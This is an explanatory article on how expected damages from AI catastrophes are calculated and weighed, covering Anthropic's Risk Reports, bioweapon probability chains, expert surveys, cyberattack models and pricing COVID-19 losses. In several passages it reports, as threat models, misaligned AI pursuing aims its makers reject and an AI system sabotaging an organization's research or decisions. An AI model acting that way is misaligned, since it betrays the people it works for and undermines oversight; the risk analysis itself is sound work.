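# Expected damages from an AI catastrophe, and how they are weighed against the cost of delay

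## What an expected-damage figure is

Expected damages measure risk. Analysts calculate them by multiplying the probability of each harm they consider by its size, then adding the results. Engineers have long used such sums to compare the dangers of dikes, dams and nuclear reactors. AI developers, economists and forecasters now apply them to catastrophes that advanced AI might cause or help someone cause. There is no agreed threshold for what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some definitions start at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while others include only events on the scale of humanity losing control of its civilization.

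A developer that holds a model back for three months, or slows its own researchers with extra checks, gives up revenue and may deprive other people of something useful. Expected damages express the danger that these precautions are meant to reduce in the same unit as that loss, usually dollars per year, so that a decision-maker can compare the two.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an example in its August 2026 Risk Report on the catastrophic risks of its own systems. If an event as damaging as COVID-19 has a 1% chance of happening each year, the company wrote, the expected damages could be hundreds of billions of dollars or more (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

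The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the company had quoted an October 2020 projection by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) of how far world output would fall short of its pre-pandemic path: $11 trillion over 2020–21, growing to $28 trillion over 2020–25. One percent of those losses is:

- 0.01 × $11 trillion = $110 billion a year
- 0.01 × $28 trillion = $280 billion a year

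Changing only the time window changes the answer by a factor of two and a half. Neither sum includes a monetary value for the deaths, and economists disagree about the total once they add one. Anthropic was working out what a 1% probability would imply and did not claim that the probability is 1%.

### The formula and its units

In symbols, expected damages are

E = Σ pᵢ × Dᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that scenario i happens within a year, Dᵢ is the damage in dollars if it does, and Σ means "add up over all the scenarios". A probability per year times an amount of money gives money per year. In TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, the unit is euros per year. An analyst who counts lives instead gets expected deaths per year by the same multiplication.

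The $280 billion per year is the expected cost of pandemics that begin in a given year, including the losses they cause in later years, not a forecast of what the economy will lose during that year. Most of the IMF's $28 trillion falls after 2021, but the calculation assigns the whole loss to the year in which the pandemic starts.

When there is more than one scenario, the analyst adds the products. In an invented example, a $200 billion cyberattack has a 5% chance of happening each year, an $11 trillion pandemic has a 1% chance, and a $500 trillion collapse has a 0.01% chance. The products are $10 billion, $110 billion and $50 billion, for a total of $170 billion a year. The cyberattack is 500 times as likely as the collapse but contributes a fifth as much to the total. If the scenarios overlap, the analyst will count some of the damage twice. For example, if the pandemic could cause the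 collapse, the analyst should count that outcome under only one of the two scenarios.

Anthropic broke the terms down further in August, in its analysis of misaligned models (roughly, models that act on aims their makers would reject). It expressed each risk as the product of the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. In the pandemic example, safeguards that prevented half of the damage would reduce the figure from $110 billion a year to $55 billion. Mowshowitz called the formula an accounting identity, correct by definition and helpful only to someone who can measure the parts. That is fair, although anyone using it must at least say which part a proposed safeguard is meant to reduce.

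### What "expected" means

In this calculation, "expected" means "average, weighted by probability" rather than the everyday "likely to happen", and the average may be a value that never occurs. With a 1% annual probability of an $11 trillion loss, the damage from this source is zero in 99 years out of 100 and $11 trillion in the other, which averages $110 billion a year. The figure resembles a fair insurance premium, in that an insurer who collected it every year for many centuries would roughly break even if the 1% was right.

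A 1% chance of an AI catastrophe this year can be read as a degree of belief, which has a meaning even if the event happens once or never. It can't be measured by repeated trials, because those would take centuries of constant conditions, and AI changes every few months. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which engineers still use, defines a probability as a number for a person's degree of belief and a frequency as the result of repeated trials, which serves only to calibrate the probability. Its example is a well-mixed basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance this year is as confident of it as of drawing, blindfolded, one of the coupons numbered 1 to 10.

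On this reading, an expected-damage figure depends on what the analyst knows. Two analysts with different evidence can both calculate correctly and reach different totals. Kaplan and Garrick held that two rational people with identical evidence must agree, but that standard is hard to meet on this subject because a few companies hold much of the evidence.

Small annual probabilities also add up over time. In *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008), Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, gave the example of the 2005 flood in New Orleans. The US Army Corps of Engineers had put the annual probability of the flood at 0.33%, which Posner pointed out is almost 10% over thirty years. A constant annual probability of 1% gives a 26% chance of at least one event over the same period. The annual probability of an AI catastrophe probably won't stay constant, since both the models and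 the safeguards keep changing, so an estimate of it is best read as applying to a single year.

### Different risks, same figure

Multiplication discards information. The three hypothetical risks below have identical expected damages.

| Annual probability | Damages if it happens | Expected damages | Chance of at least one event in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 trillion | $100 billion a year | 96% |
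| 1% | $10 trillion | $100 billion a year | 26% |
| 0.1% | $100 trillion | $100 billion a year | 3% |

Over a generation, a government facing the 10% risk will almost certainly see the event, probably more than once, and can check its estimates against what happens. If the risk is 0.1%, the government will most likely see nothing in that time, whether its estimate is right or ten times too high. The $100 trillion loss is also roughly the world's annual output, more than any insurer or treasury could absorb.

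Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as "probability times consequence" because they thought it misleading to equate a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. They proposed replacing the single number with a risk curve, which shows, for any level of damage, the probability that the actual damage will be at least that great. The rows of the table would give three different curves with the same average. Because the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities, they recommended drawing a family of curves to show that uncertainty.

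Damages are called heavy-tailed when rare, enormous events dominate the average, as they do for asteroid impacts. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) put the expected toll from impacts at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all of it from the largest and rarest strikes. An impact large enough to kill most people on Earth happens about once every 50 to 100 million years. Heavy-tailed damages give rise to some of the more serious objections to deciding by expected value.

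### How Anthropic uses the idea

A footnote to an appendix of the February Risk Report defines expected damages as the probability of each potential harm times its size, summed over all potential harms, which is the formula above. Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of the total and at other times reasons informally about which threats are likely to combine high likelihood with high damages, so much of the work is ranking threats without calculating a dollar figure.

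The footnote belongs to a list of criteria for choosing which threats get priority. Anthropic looks for a combination of high potential damages and high likelihood, which amounts to high expected damages. It asks whether AI clearly adds to the risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions create. It checks scenarios against history and ranks a type of attack lower if past cases have been rare or mild, unless there is a specific reason to think AI will change the pattern. It also considers whether work on one threat would prepare the company for others, and whether a threat would arrive with little warning, which would justify putting more of the effort into prevention.

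Anthropic, for example, puts biological threats with pandemic potential first among weapons risks. It argues that their consequences are severe enough to make the expected harm substantial even if few people ever attempt an attack. It ranks chemical weapons lower because it thinks an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach catastrophic scale, and each would be an opportunity for detection.

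Two risks can sometimes be compared without estimating D, the damage a catastrophe would do. Anthropic also worries about sabotage, in which an AI system working inside an important organization tampers with the organization's decisions or research and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. The company notes that if sabotage raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe itself. For example, if the probability rises from 2% to 3%, sabotage adds an expected harm of 1% of D to the original 2% of D. The ratio is one half whatever the value of D, so the two risks are of similar magnitude.

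The conclusions, however, are given in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's overall ratings in February ranged from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", and in August it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz complained that nobody has strictly defined these grades. This matters more for catastrophes than for ordinary risks, because a very low probability of catastrophe can still mean large expected damages. For example, a 0.01% annual chance of losing $100 trillion amounts to expected damages of $10 billion a year.

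### Origins of the method

After a dispute over the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear power plants, Kaplan and Garrick proposed that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario forms a "triplet" with its probability and consequence, and the risk is the complete set of triplets. Expected damages reduce the set to a single number, the sum of each scenario's probability multiplied by its consequence.

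Critics of the reactor study had said that no list of scenarios could ever be complete, and that the real danger lay in what the analysts had failed to imagine. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and added a category called "other", with its own probability. The evidence for that probability is that nothing of the kind has happened so far, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, determines how much weight that evidence gets. Mowshowitz raises a similar objection about AI. He says that Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could do catastrophic harm, argues against each, and then treats the argument as covering everything else. Adding an "other" category would be a natural fix, but a few years without a catastrophe, while the models keep changing, are weak evidence that its probability is small.

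Expected-damage calculations were applied to reactors first and to the end of the world later. One early case was the worry that a particle collider might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists regarded this as extremely unlikely on theoretical grounds. They also derived upper bounds on the probability from the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic rays. Parson reports bounds of 1 in 500 million per year from one team and 1 in 500,000 from another. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, argued in 2002 that such bounds are not reassuring by themselves once they are expressed as expected deaths. With about six billion people then alive, they allow for up to 12 expected deaths a year in the first case and 12,000 in the second.

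Posner brought the approach to a wider public in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He examined asteroid impacts, the strangelet scenario, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism, and argued that cost-benefit analysis helps with all of them even when the probabilities are little better than informed guesses. He set aside superintelligent machines as a danger that would need decades of further science. In a talk on the book that Reason magazine covered, he valued the damage from a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each life and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. He compared this with federal research spending of $2 billion a year. Expected damages equal that budget if the annual probability of the attack is one in 500,000, so anyone who thinks it is more likely than that has reason to ask whether more spending would help.

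Posner's dollar figures also show how much freedom the method leaves the analyst. A hostile review from the Mises Institute cites his estimate of $600 trillion for human extinction, which is less than his figure for the attack on the United States. The $600 trillion comes to under $100,000 for each person alive in 2004. Parson was persuaded that all four dangers deserve more attention, but found that Posner's case for each rested on arguments specific to that danger, and that he had applied the common framework thinly and unevenly. The economist Charles Jones has since done similar arithmetic for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

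### Four inputs to ask about

To interpret a figure such as $110 billion a year, readers need to know where the probability came from. The 1% in Anthropic's example is a round number chosen for illustration, and if the true value were 0.1%, the figure would fall to $11 billion. Readers also need to know which losses the analyst counted, over how many years, and what dollar value they put on a life.

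An expected-damage figure also depends on whose risk it covers. A pandemic can begin without help from AI, and an attacker who can't get help from one company's model may get it from another's. Anthropic therefore distinguishes marginal risk, the risk its systems add to that already posed by other developers' systems, from absolute risk, the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The expected damage from the same catastrophe can be large in absolute terms even when the marginal figure is small.

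The last step is to compare expected damages with the cost of reducing them. Kaplan and Garrick insisted that no risk is acceptable in isolation, since a rational person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and refuses even then if the same benefits are available with less risk. If expected damages are $110 billion a year, a safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk would avert $11 billion, which could justify a cost of $1 billion but not $50 billion.

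## Where the annual probability comes from

Analysts can estimate the annual probability of a natural pandemic from past events. A model in the National Academies' *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016) uses a 3% annual probability, based on three past events, and holds it fixed while simulating 10,000 centuries of losses. Even this estimate is imprecise, because three events in a hundred years are compatible with a true annual probability from about 0.6% to 9%.

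AI has caused no catastrophe on that scale, so its probability can't be estimated from past frequency. Even if the annual probability had been 50%, there would still have been a 6% chance of no catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT's release.

Analysts therefore rely on judgement. They split the event into steps and multiply the probabilities, ask experts for the overall probability directly, or build a detailed model of particular scenarios.

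### Multiplying the steps

Anthropic described three steps that would all have to happen for novel chemical or biological weapons to cause a catastrophe: a well-resourced group tries to design a weapon more dangerous than any before it, the attempt succeeds, and someone uses the weapon or releases it by accident. In February the company called each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely". It gave no probabilities and warned that its uncertainty about this threat was especially high. The August report gave probabilities for the steps, which Mowshowitz relays. In the table, "success" means a weapon much worse than COVID-19.

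| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A given actor makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| An attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone uses or releases the weapon within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| All three, for one actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All three, for ten actors | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

The ten actors in the last row are an inference. Mowshowitz gives no number and asks what it is. He does report that Anthropic puts 1 in 50 per decade at the high end and cites other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000, and ten actors reproduce both figures exactly. (Ten times one actor's probability is strictly the expected number of events, not the chance of at least one, but with numbers this small the two are almost equal.)

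That leaves a 400-fold range. An obvious way to choose one number is to take the midpoint on a log scale. This is 1 in 1,000 per decade, which is 20 times the low end and a twentieth of the high end. If the analyst's uncertainty about each step is symmetric on that scale, 1 in 1,000 is also the median, so the true value is as likely to be above it as below.

Expected damages should be calculated from the average of the possible probabilities, not the median. Suppose an analyst thinks the true chance of a catastrophe is either 1 in 50 or 1 in 20,000, and finds the two equally believable. Her overall probability is the average of the two, or about 1 in 100, because there is a 50% chance that the true figure is 1 in 50. Using the midpoint on a log scale, 1 in 1,000, would understate her expected damages by a factor of ten.

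Most people would spread their uncertainty over the whole range instead of putting it all at the two ends. If an input is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b on a log scale, its average is

(b − a) / ln(b / a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a range of 1–10% this gives 3.9%, and for 5–20% it gives 10.8%. If the inputs are independent, the average for ten actors is

10 × 0.039 × 0.039 × 0.108 ≈ 0.00165

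or about 1 in 600 per decade. That is roughly 65% more than the median. Anthropic expects damages at least ten times those of COVID-19, so $110 trillion is a reasonable figure to try, going by the IMF's lower estimate. The expected damages are then $11 billion a year using the median, $18 billion using the average, and $220 billion using the high end.

The result depends on the choice to spread each input evenly on a log scale. Spreading the inputs evenly on an ordinary scale, over the same ranges, would give averages of 5.5%, 5.5% and 12.5%, and a probability of about 1 in 260 per decade.

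### When the steps are not independent

Correlation between the inputs raises the average further. An analyst who underestimates how much AI helps weapon designers will probably set both the chance of success and the chance of an attempt too low, since groups are more willing to start projects that look feasible. In the extreme case, where all three inputs are always at the same point in their ranges, the median is still 1 in 1,000, but the average rises from 1 in 600 to 1 in 300.

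A separate problem arises if the actors differ from one another. In an invented example, half of them are capable and half are not. A capable actor has a 10% chance of trying and a 10% chance of succeeding if it does, while for the others both numbers are 1%. Both numbers average 5.5% across all actors, and multiplying those averages gives 0.30%. The correct figure is the average of 1% and 0.01%, which is about 0.51%. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because the actors who try are mostly the ones more likely to succeed. The second row should contain the chance of success *among those who make an attempt*, but it is easy to estimate the average across all actors by mistake.

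Mowshowitz makes a related point about the first row. He thinks large states would attempt such weapons far more often than 1–10% of the time if they believed success was likely. He also distrusts arguments that an event is improbable because several improbable things must happen first. This argument requires only three. Anthropic itself thinks the first is probably under way somewhere, and accidental releases have happened before.

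Existing programs could raise the estimate considerably. If one actor is certain to make an attempt, and the other two steps are at their log midpoints of about 3% and 10%, that actor alone contributes a probability of about 1 in 300 per decade, three times the median for all ten actors together. But a secret weapons program is not necessarily an attempt to build something unprecedented, so the existence of programs does not settle the first input.

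Mowshowitz's other objections would also raise the estimate. He argues that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, and that an actor may try more than once. A 5–20% chance of use or release per decade seems "crazy low" to him, particularly for accidents. He would not put the total as low as 0.2% a year even without AI, and he thinks an analyst who gets such a number from a very uncertain threat model should be suspicious of it. He doesn't offer his own chain of probabilities, and there is some evidence against a higher estimate. Decades of state weapons programs have not led to a pandemic far worse than COVID-19, which puts some limit on the product of the three steps before AI, although it doesn't show which of them is small.

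### A second chain, with its uncertainty attached

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), which Anthropic cites in its February report, applies the same method to a different threat, an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, multiplied six quantities, from the number of people with a relevant education to the number of deaths if an attack became an epidemic. He then ran simulations that varied the inputs within their ranges.

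Righetti put the annual probability at 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. He estimated that it would rise to 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%, if future AI systems crossed two specified capability thresholds and nobody took countermeasures. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and he valued the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave their own inputs. Their median probabilities were lower, at 0.1% without the AI systems and 0.6% with them.

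The central figures are 50th percentiles, so the difference between medians and averages matters again. The 90% range around the 2,000 deaths runs from 146 to 35,000. If the simulated values roughly follow a bell curve on a log scale, the average is about four times the median, or some 8,000 deaths a year. The same correction raises the 14,000, with its range of 1,200 to 305,000, to more than 50,000. On that assumption, the added harm is several times the published $100 billion, with no change to any of Righetti's inputs. A decision-maker who multiplies the central number by a dollar value will get too low a figure, and the error is larger when the stated range is wider.

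### Asking experts

An analyst can ask informed people for the probability of the catastrophe itself instead of estimating the steps that lead to it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025, and its 272 participants included academics, government policymakers, corporate risk managers, and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes.

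In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts considered 24 risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, false information, loss of privacy and rising inequality. They spread their probability for each risk over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or another civilization-scale harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. They did this twice for 2025–2030, once assuming that governments and companies carry on as now and once assuming that they adopt pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards.

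Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within the five years. With safeguards, it still put all 24 above 5% and five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power.

These probabilities are hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, which is over 30% a year. If the risks overlapped completely, so that one event counted under all 18 headings, the total would be 10%. The panel's beliefs imply a total somewhere in between, since a disaster involving an AI-designed weapon would count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Multiplying each of the 24 probabilities by a damage figure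 and adding the results would therefore count a lot of the harm several times.

The definition of a catastrophe is also very broad. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's annual output and, by Righetti's conversion, equals some 12,000 deaths, far fewer than a million. The experts may well be right that rising inequality has a 10% chance of costing $100 billion in five years, but that doesn't justify multiplying the 10% by the damages of a pandemic.

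### From 2050 back to a single year

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) put a simpler question to another panel, made up of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, they estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

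If the annual probability p is constant, the chance of getting through n years without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance P of at least one event satisfies

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

From mid-2026 to the end of 2050 is about 24.5 years, so a P of 62% corresponds to 3.9% a year, 70% to 4.8%, and 35% to 1.7%. Dividing 62% by 24.5 would give only 2.5%, because division makes no allowance for the chance of more than one event. Division works well for small probabilities, such as converting 2% per decade to 0.2% a year.

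The institute also collected forecasts of when the event would happen, if it does. Experts and superforecasters put a quarter of the probability by the end of 2031 and half by 2035. A constant 3.9% a year would put about 31% of it by the end of 2031 and 50% by the end of 2035, so the constant rate is a tolerable summary of these forecasts. It is a little high for the next few years, because a quarter of 62% is 15.5%, or about 3% a year up to the end of 2031.

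There are better reasons to doubt it in the panel's answers about a far larger disaster, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute asked for those probabilities under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert's cumulative probabilities were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 with slow progress, against 1%, 5% and 10% with rapid progress. Converted to annual rates, they look like this:

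| Period | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% a year | 0.22% a year |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% a year | 0.21% a year |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% a year | 0.11% a year |

The conversion is rough, because it treats medians from separate questions as if one person had given them all. Still, the annual rate changes by a factor of about two within each scenario and differs by a factor of four to twelve between scenarios. A single rate for the next 24 years therefore averages over very different scenarios.

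A warning event could also change the rate. Some of the forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a death toll of 10% became possible. The rate an analyst should use also falls with each year that passes without a catastrophe, even if the underlying risk stays the same. If she gives equal weight to a true annual probability of 8% and one of 0.5%, her estimate for the first year is 4.25%. After ten years without a catastrophe, her estimate under Bayes' theorem falls to about 2.9%, because such a period is much more likely if the lower number is right.

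An annual probability means little without its threshold, as the two sets of answers also show. A 4% annual chance of an event that just meets the lower threshold, with 50 deaths, amounts to two expected deaths a year. If the event instead does $100 billion in damage, the same 4% amounts to $4 billion a year. A 0.2% annual chance of losing a tenth of humanity amounts to more than 1.6 million expected deaths a year. Damages are heavy-tailed, and the rarer event accounts for almost all of the expected deaths even though it is a twentieth as likely. The respondents thought the smaller event would most likely come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, so the 62% is mostly a forecast about accidents and crime.

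### Comparing the two panels

The surveys disagree. MIT's panel gave each of 18 risks more than a 10% chance in five years, while the institute's experts gave about a 15% chance to at least one qualifying event by 2031, even though their survey used the same dollar threshold and a far lower threshold for deaths. Part of the gap exists because the MIT study included intangible harms. People may also give a higher total probability when they answer 24 narrow questions than when they answer one broad question.

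The two groups also summarize their panels differently, MIT with means and the Forecasting Research Institute with medians. If nine experts on a panel of ten put the annual probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 1.1%. Using the mean instead of the median would make the expected damages about eleven times as large.

The argument for the mean is the same as for the chain of steps. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability of the event is the average of their answers. But the mean then depends almost entirely on the tenth expert, who may know something the others don't, or may have misread the question. The median limits the effect of a careless answer, but it also leaves out how worried the most worried experts are. Anyone making a decision about catastrophes would want both numbers, together with the tenth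 expert's reasons.

### Modelling scenarios

Engineers who assess nuclear plants use a more detailed method than a three-step chain or a survey question. They describe specific accidents, estimate every part of each one, and combine the estimates by computer. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, has built nine models of this kind for cyberattacks that use AI. Each covers one combination of attacker, target and type of attack.

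In these models, the expected annual damage is the product of the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, and the cost of a successful attempt. SaferAI first estimated these quantities for attackers without AI, largely from data that predate 2024. To estimate how AI would change them, it asked experts how likely a given stage would be to succeed if the attacker had a model that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. The test problems came from two public sets of cybersecurity tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.

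Nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess and a range for each quantity. They discussed their differences, with superforecasters moderating, and then answered again. The software repeatedly draws random values from the ranges to produce a distribution of annual damage. This distribution is close to the risk curve Kaplan and Garrick wanted, and an analyst can read both the median and the average from it.

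The experts fully estimated one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. The estimated damage rose with AI capability, and the uncertainty widened considerably. The estimates also depended much more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores, probably because the BountyBench tasks are harder and more realistic. Estimating this scenario took eight weeks and $10,000. To cover more scenarios, SaferAI tried replacing the experts with language models. The models' probabilities roughly matched the experts', but their estimates of the number of attackers and the damage were more conservative.

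SaferAI has not yet tested the models against real incidents, and warns against using the results for decisions without further validation. The models treat the inputs as independent and hold defenses fixed while attackers improve. SaferAI justifies publishing the results anyway by citing the Reactor Safety Study. The US nuclear regulator partly rejected that study's findings in 1979, but the study had correctly identified seemingly minor failures as a major source of danger, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such failures.

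### Should the analyst just ask for the total?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this calculation improves on asking cybersecurity experts to examine a new model, learn what it can do, and estimate the annual damage themselves. He thought the experts would do better because the multiplication assumes a fixed number of attackers and fixed defenses, while experts would take into account how both change. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them. If defenders lose a lot of money, they will spend more on defense, and the easiest targets will already have been hit.

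SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that older research on eliciting probabilities supports splitting a question into parts. A direct question also lets each expert imagine a different scenario, so the answers may differ for reasons unrelated to the risk. A total on its own doesn't show where the risk comes from, which a company needs to know to choose a safeguard.

SaferAI had also mentioned that experts reach consensus more easily on narrow questions. Roger thought this was a bad reason to prefer them, because experts who agree on every part but not on the total must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organizers hide that disagreement by choosing the model themselves. SaferAI conceded that its models are static, and that it wasn't sure whether the gain from narrow questions remains once the answers are combined. It would like to use both methods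 and check one against the other, but has lacked the time and money.

Roger's objection seems right where behavior responds to success, as it does in crime. But a direct estimate, such as the 62% from a survey, is much harder to audit because nobody can point to the part that is wrong. When Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's chain, he could point to the row he thought was wrong and say whether it was too high or too low.

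*Dark Speculation* (2025) starts from a different worry, that the most important scenarios may not be on anyone's list. People tend to assume that the worst thing that can happen is the worst thing they have seen. The paper proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, including what causes each event and what might stop it. Insurance underwriters then give each story a probability and a range of losses, and decision-makers combine the results. The process then repeats with new stories.

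The proposal keeps the writers independent of the underwriters. A vivid story tends to seem probable, and people who have spent weeks on one are badly placed to judge its chances. Underwriters are used to pricing hazards from descriptions, but they have loss records for hurricanes and fires. For AI catastrophes they would have little except the story and their own judgement. The process could add many scenarios without making the probability of any one of them much more reliable.

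### When the calculation itself may be wrong

All of these methods can produce very small numbers. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed why such numbers need special care. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

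where the bar means "given that". The published figure is usually just P(X | A), the probability if the argument is sound. Suppose a safety analysis puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is flawed, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the analysis. Making the calculation more precise would barely change the total.

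Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had particle colliders in mind, the same case that prompted Kent's objection about expected deaths. The flaw can be in the arithmetic, the model, or the underlying theory. Lord Kelvin calculated in the 1890s that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the physics he was missing.

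P(X | not A) has to be estimated without the argument, usually more crudely, because a flaw in an argument for safety isn't evidence of danger. For the chain of steps to a novel weapon, suppose there is a 5% chance that this chain-of-steps model is badly wrong, and that the risk in that case is 1% per decade. The low estimate then rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 1,800, while the high estimate of 1 in 50 hardly changes. A reader can therefore accept the top of Anthropic's range more or less as it stands, but the bottom is believable only to someone who is more than 99% sure that the three steps, the ten actors and the independence between them describe the world correctly.

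## Putting a catastrophe's damages into money

The other factor in an expected-damage figure is D, the harm a catastrophe would do. For a pandemic, an analyst might count lost output, deaths, lasting illness, lost schooling and damage to institutions. Most of these have no market price, so she has to construct one. The total depends heavily on what she counts and how she prices it, and estimates of the damage from COVID-19 still differ widely years later.

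### What COVID-19 cost

Anthropic cites several estimates to show how much damage a biological catastrophe could do. They come from the United Nations, the IMF, the economists Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), and *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022) by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

| Estimate | Losses counted | Where | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, mid-2020 | Output, 2020–21 | World | $8.5 trillion |
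| IMF, October 2020 | Output, 2020–21 | World | $11 trillion |
| IMF, October 2020 | Output, 2020–25 | World | $28 trillion |
| Glennerster, Snyder and Tan | Output, by 2024 | World | $13.8 trillion |
| Glennerster, Snyder and Tan | Future earnings lost through school disruption | World | $10–17 trillion |
| IFP | Output, schooling, deaths, illness and relief costs | United States | $16 trillion (range $10–22 trillion) |

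Schooling lost during the pandemic may have cost the world as much as lost output. Pupils will lose this money over their whole careers, so it doesn't appear in the output figures for the pandemic years. Adding it to the $13.8 trillion in lost output gives $24–31 trillion, which doesn't include any value for the deaths.

IFP's estimate for the United States does include the deaths, and it shows how much of the total depends on pricing health.

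| Item | Low ($ trillion) | High ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Goods and services bought with relief money | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Economic drag from the taxes that pay for relief | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Lost schooling | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Deaths | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Long COVID | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Anxiety, depression and eating disorders | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Total | 9.5 | 21.7 |

Deaths and illness make up about 70% of the total at both ends of the range, while lost output makes up about a ninth to a seventh. IFP left out $3.8 trillion in government cash relief because cash payments move money from future taxpayers to people today without using up goods or labor.

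The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers had also arrived at $16 trillion in 2020, which NBER's *The Economic Cost of COVID-19* puts at more than three quarters of a year's US output. The agreement is a coincidence, because their errors roughly cancelled out. Cutler and Summers expected $7.6 trillion in lost output, at least three times IFP's figure, but only 625,000 deaths and $1.6 trillion in harm to mental health. By April 2022 the United States had already had over a million excess deaths.

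Economists disagree even about lost output. USC Schaeffer's *COVID-19's Total Cost to the U.S. Economy Will Reach $14 Trillion* (2023) puts the American loss at six to eleven times IFP's figure, and slightly above the $13.8 trillion that Glennerster, Snyder and Tan give for the whole world. The USC and IFP figures differ largely because they use different baselines for a world without the pandemic. The USC team, writing in the Los Angeles Times (2023), estimated that the United States would have produced $117 trillion from 2020 to 2023 instead of $103 trillion. IFP compared actual output with the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of what the economy could sustainably produce, and by that measure the shortfall was small and brief.

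Lost output can also be a poor guide to how many people a disaster kills. Martin and Pindyck (2019) write in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that the 1918 flu killed 4–5% of the people of Europe and the United States but had a minimal effect on GDP. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan cite a higher estimate of the economic damage, 6% of GDP. Under either estimate, counting only lost output would miss most of the harm.

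### The value of a statistical life

To include deaths, governments use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to cut their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The VSL is therefore $10 million:

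VSL = payment per person ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million

Nobody in the example has offered $10 million to save a particular person, and the agency stresses that the value of a statistical life (VSL) is not the price of preventing a certain death.

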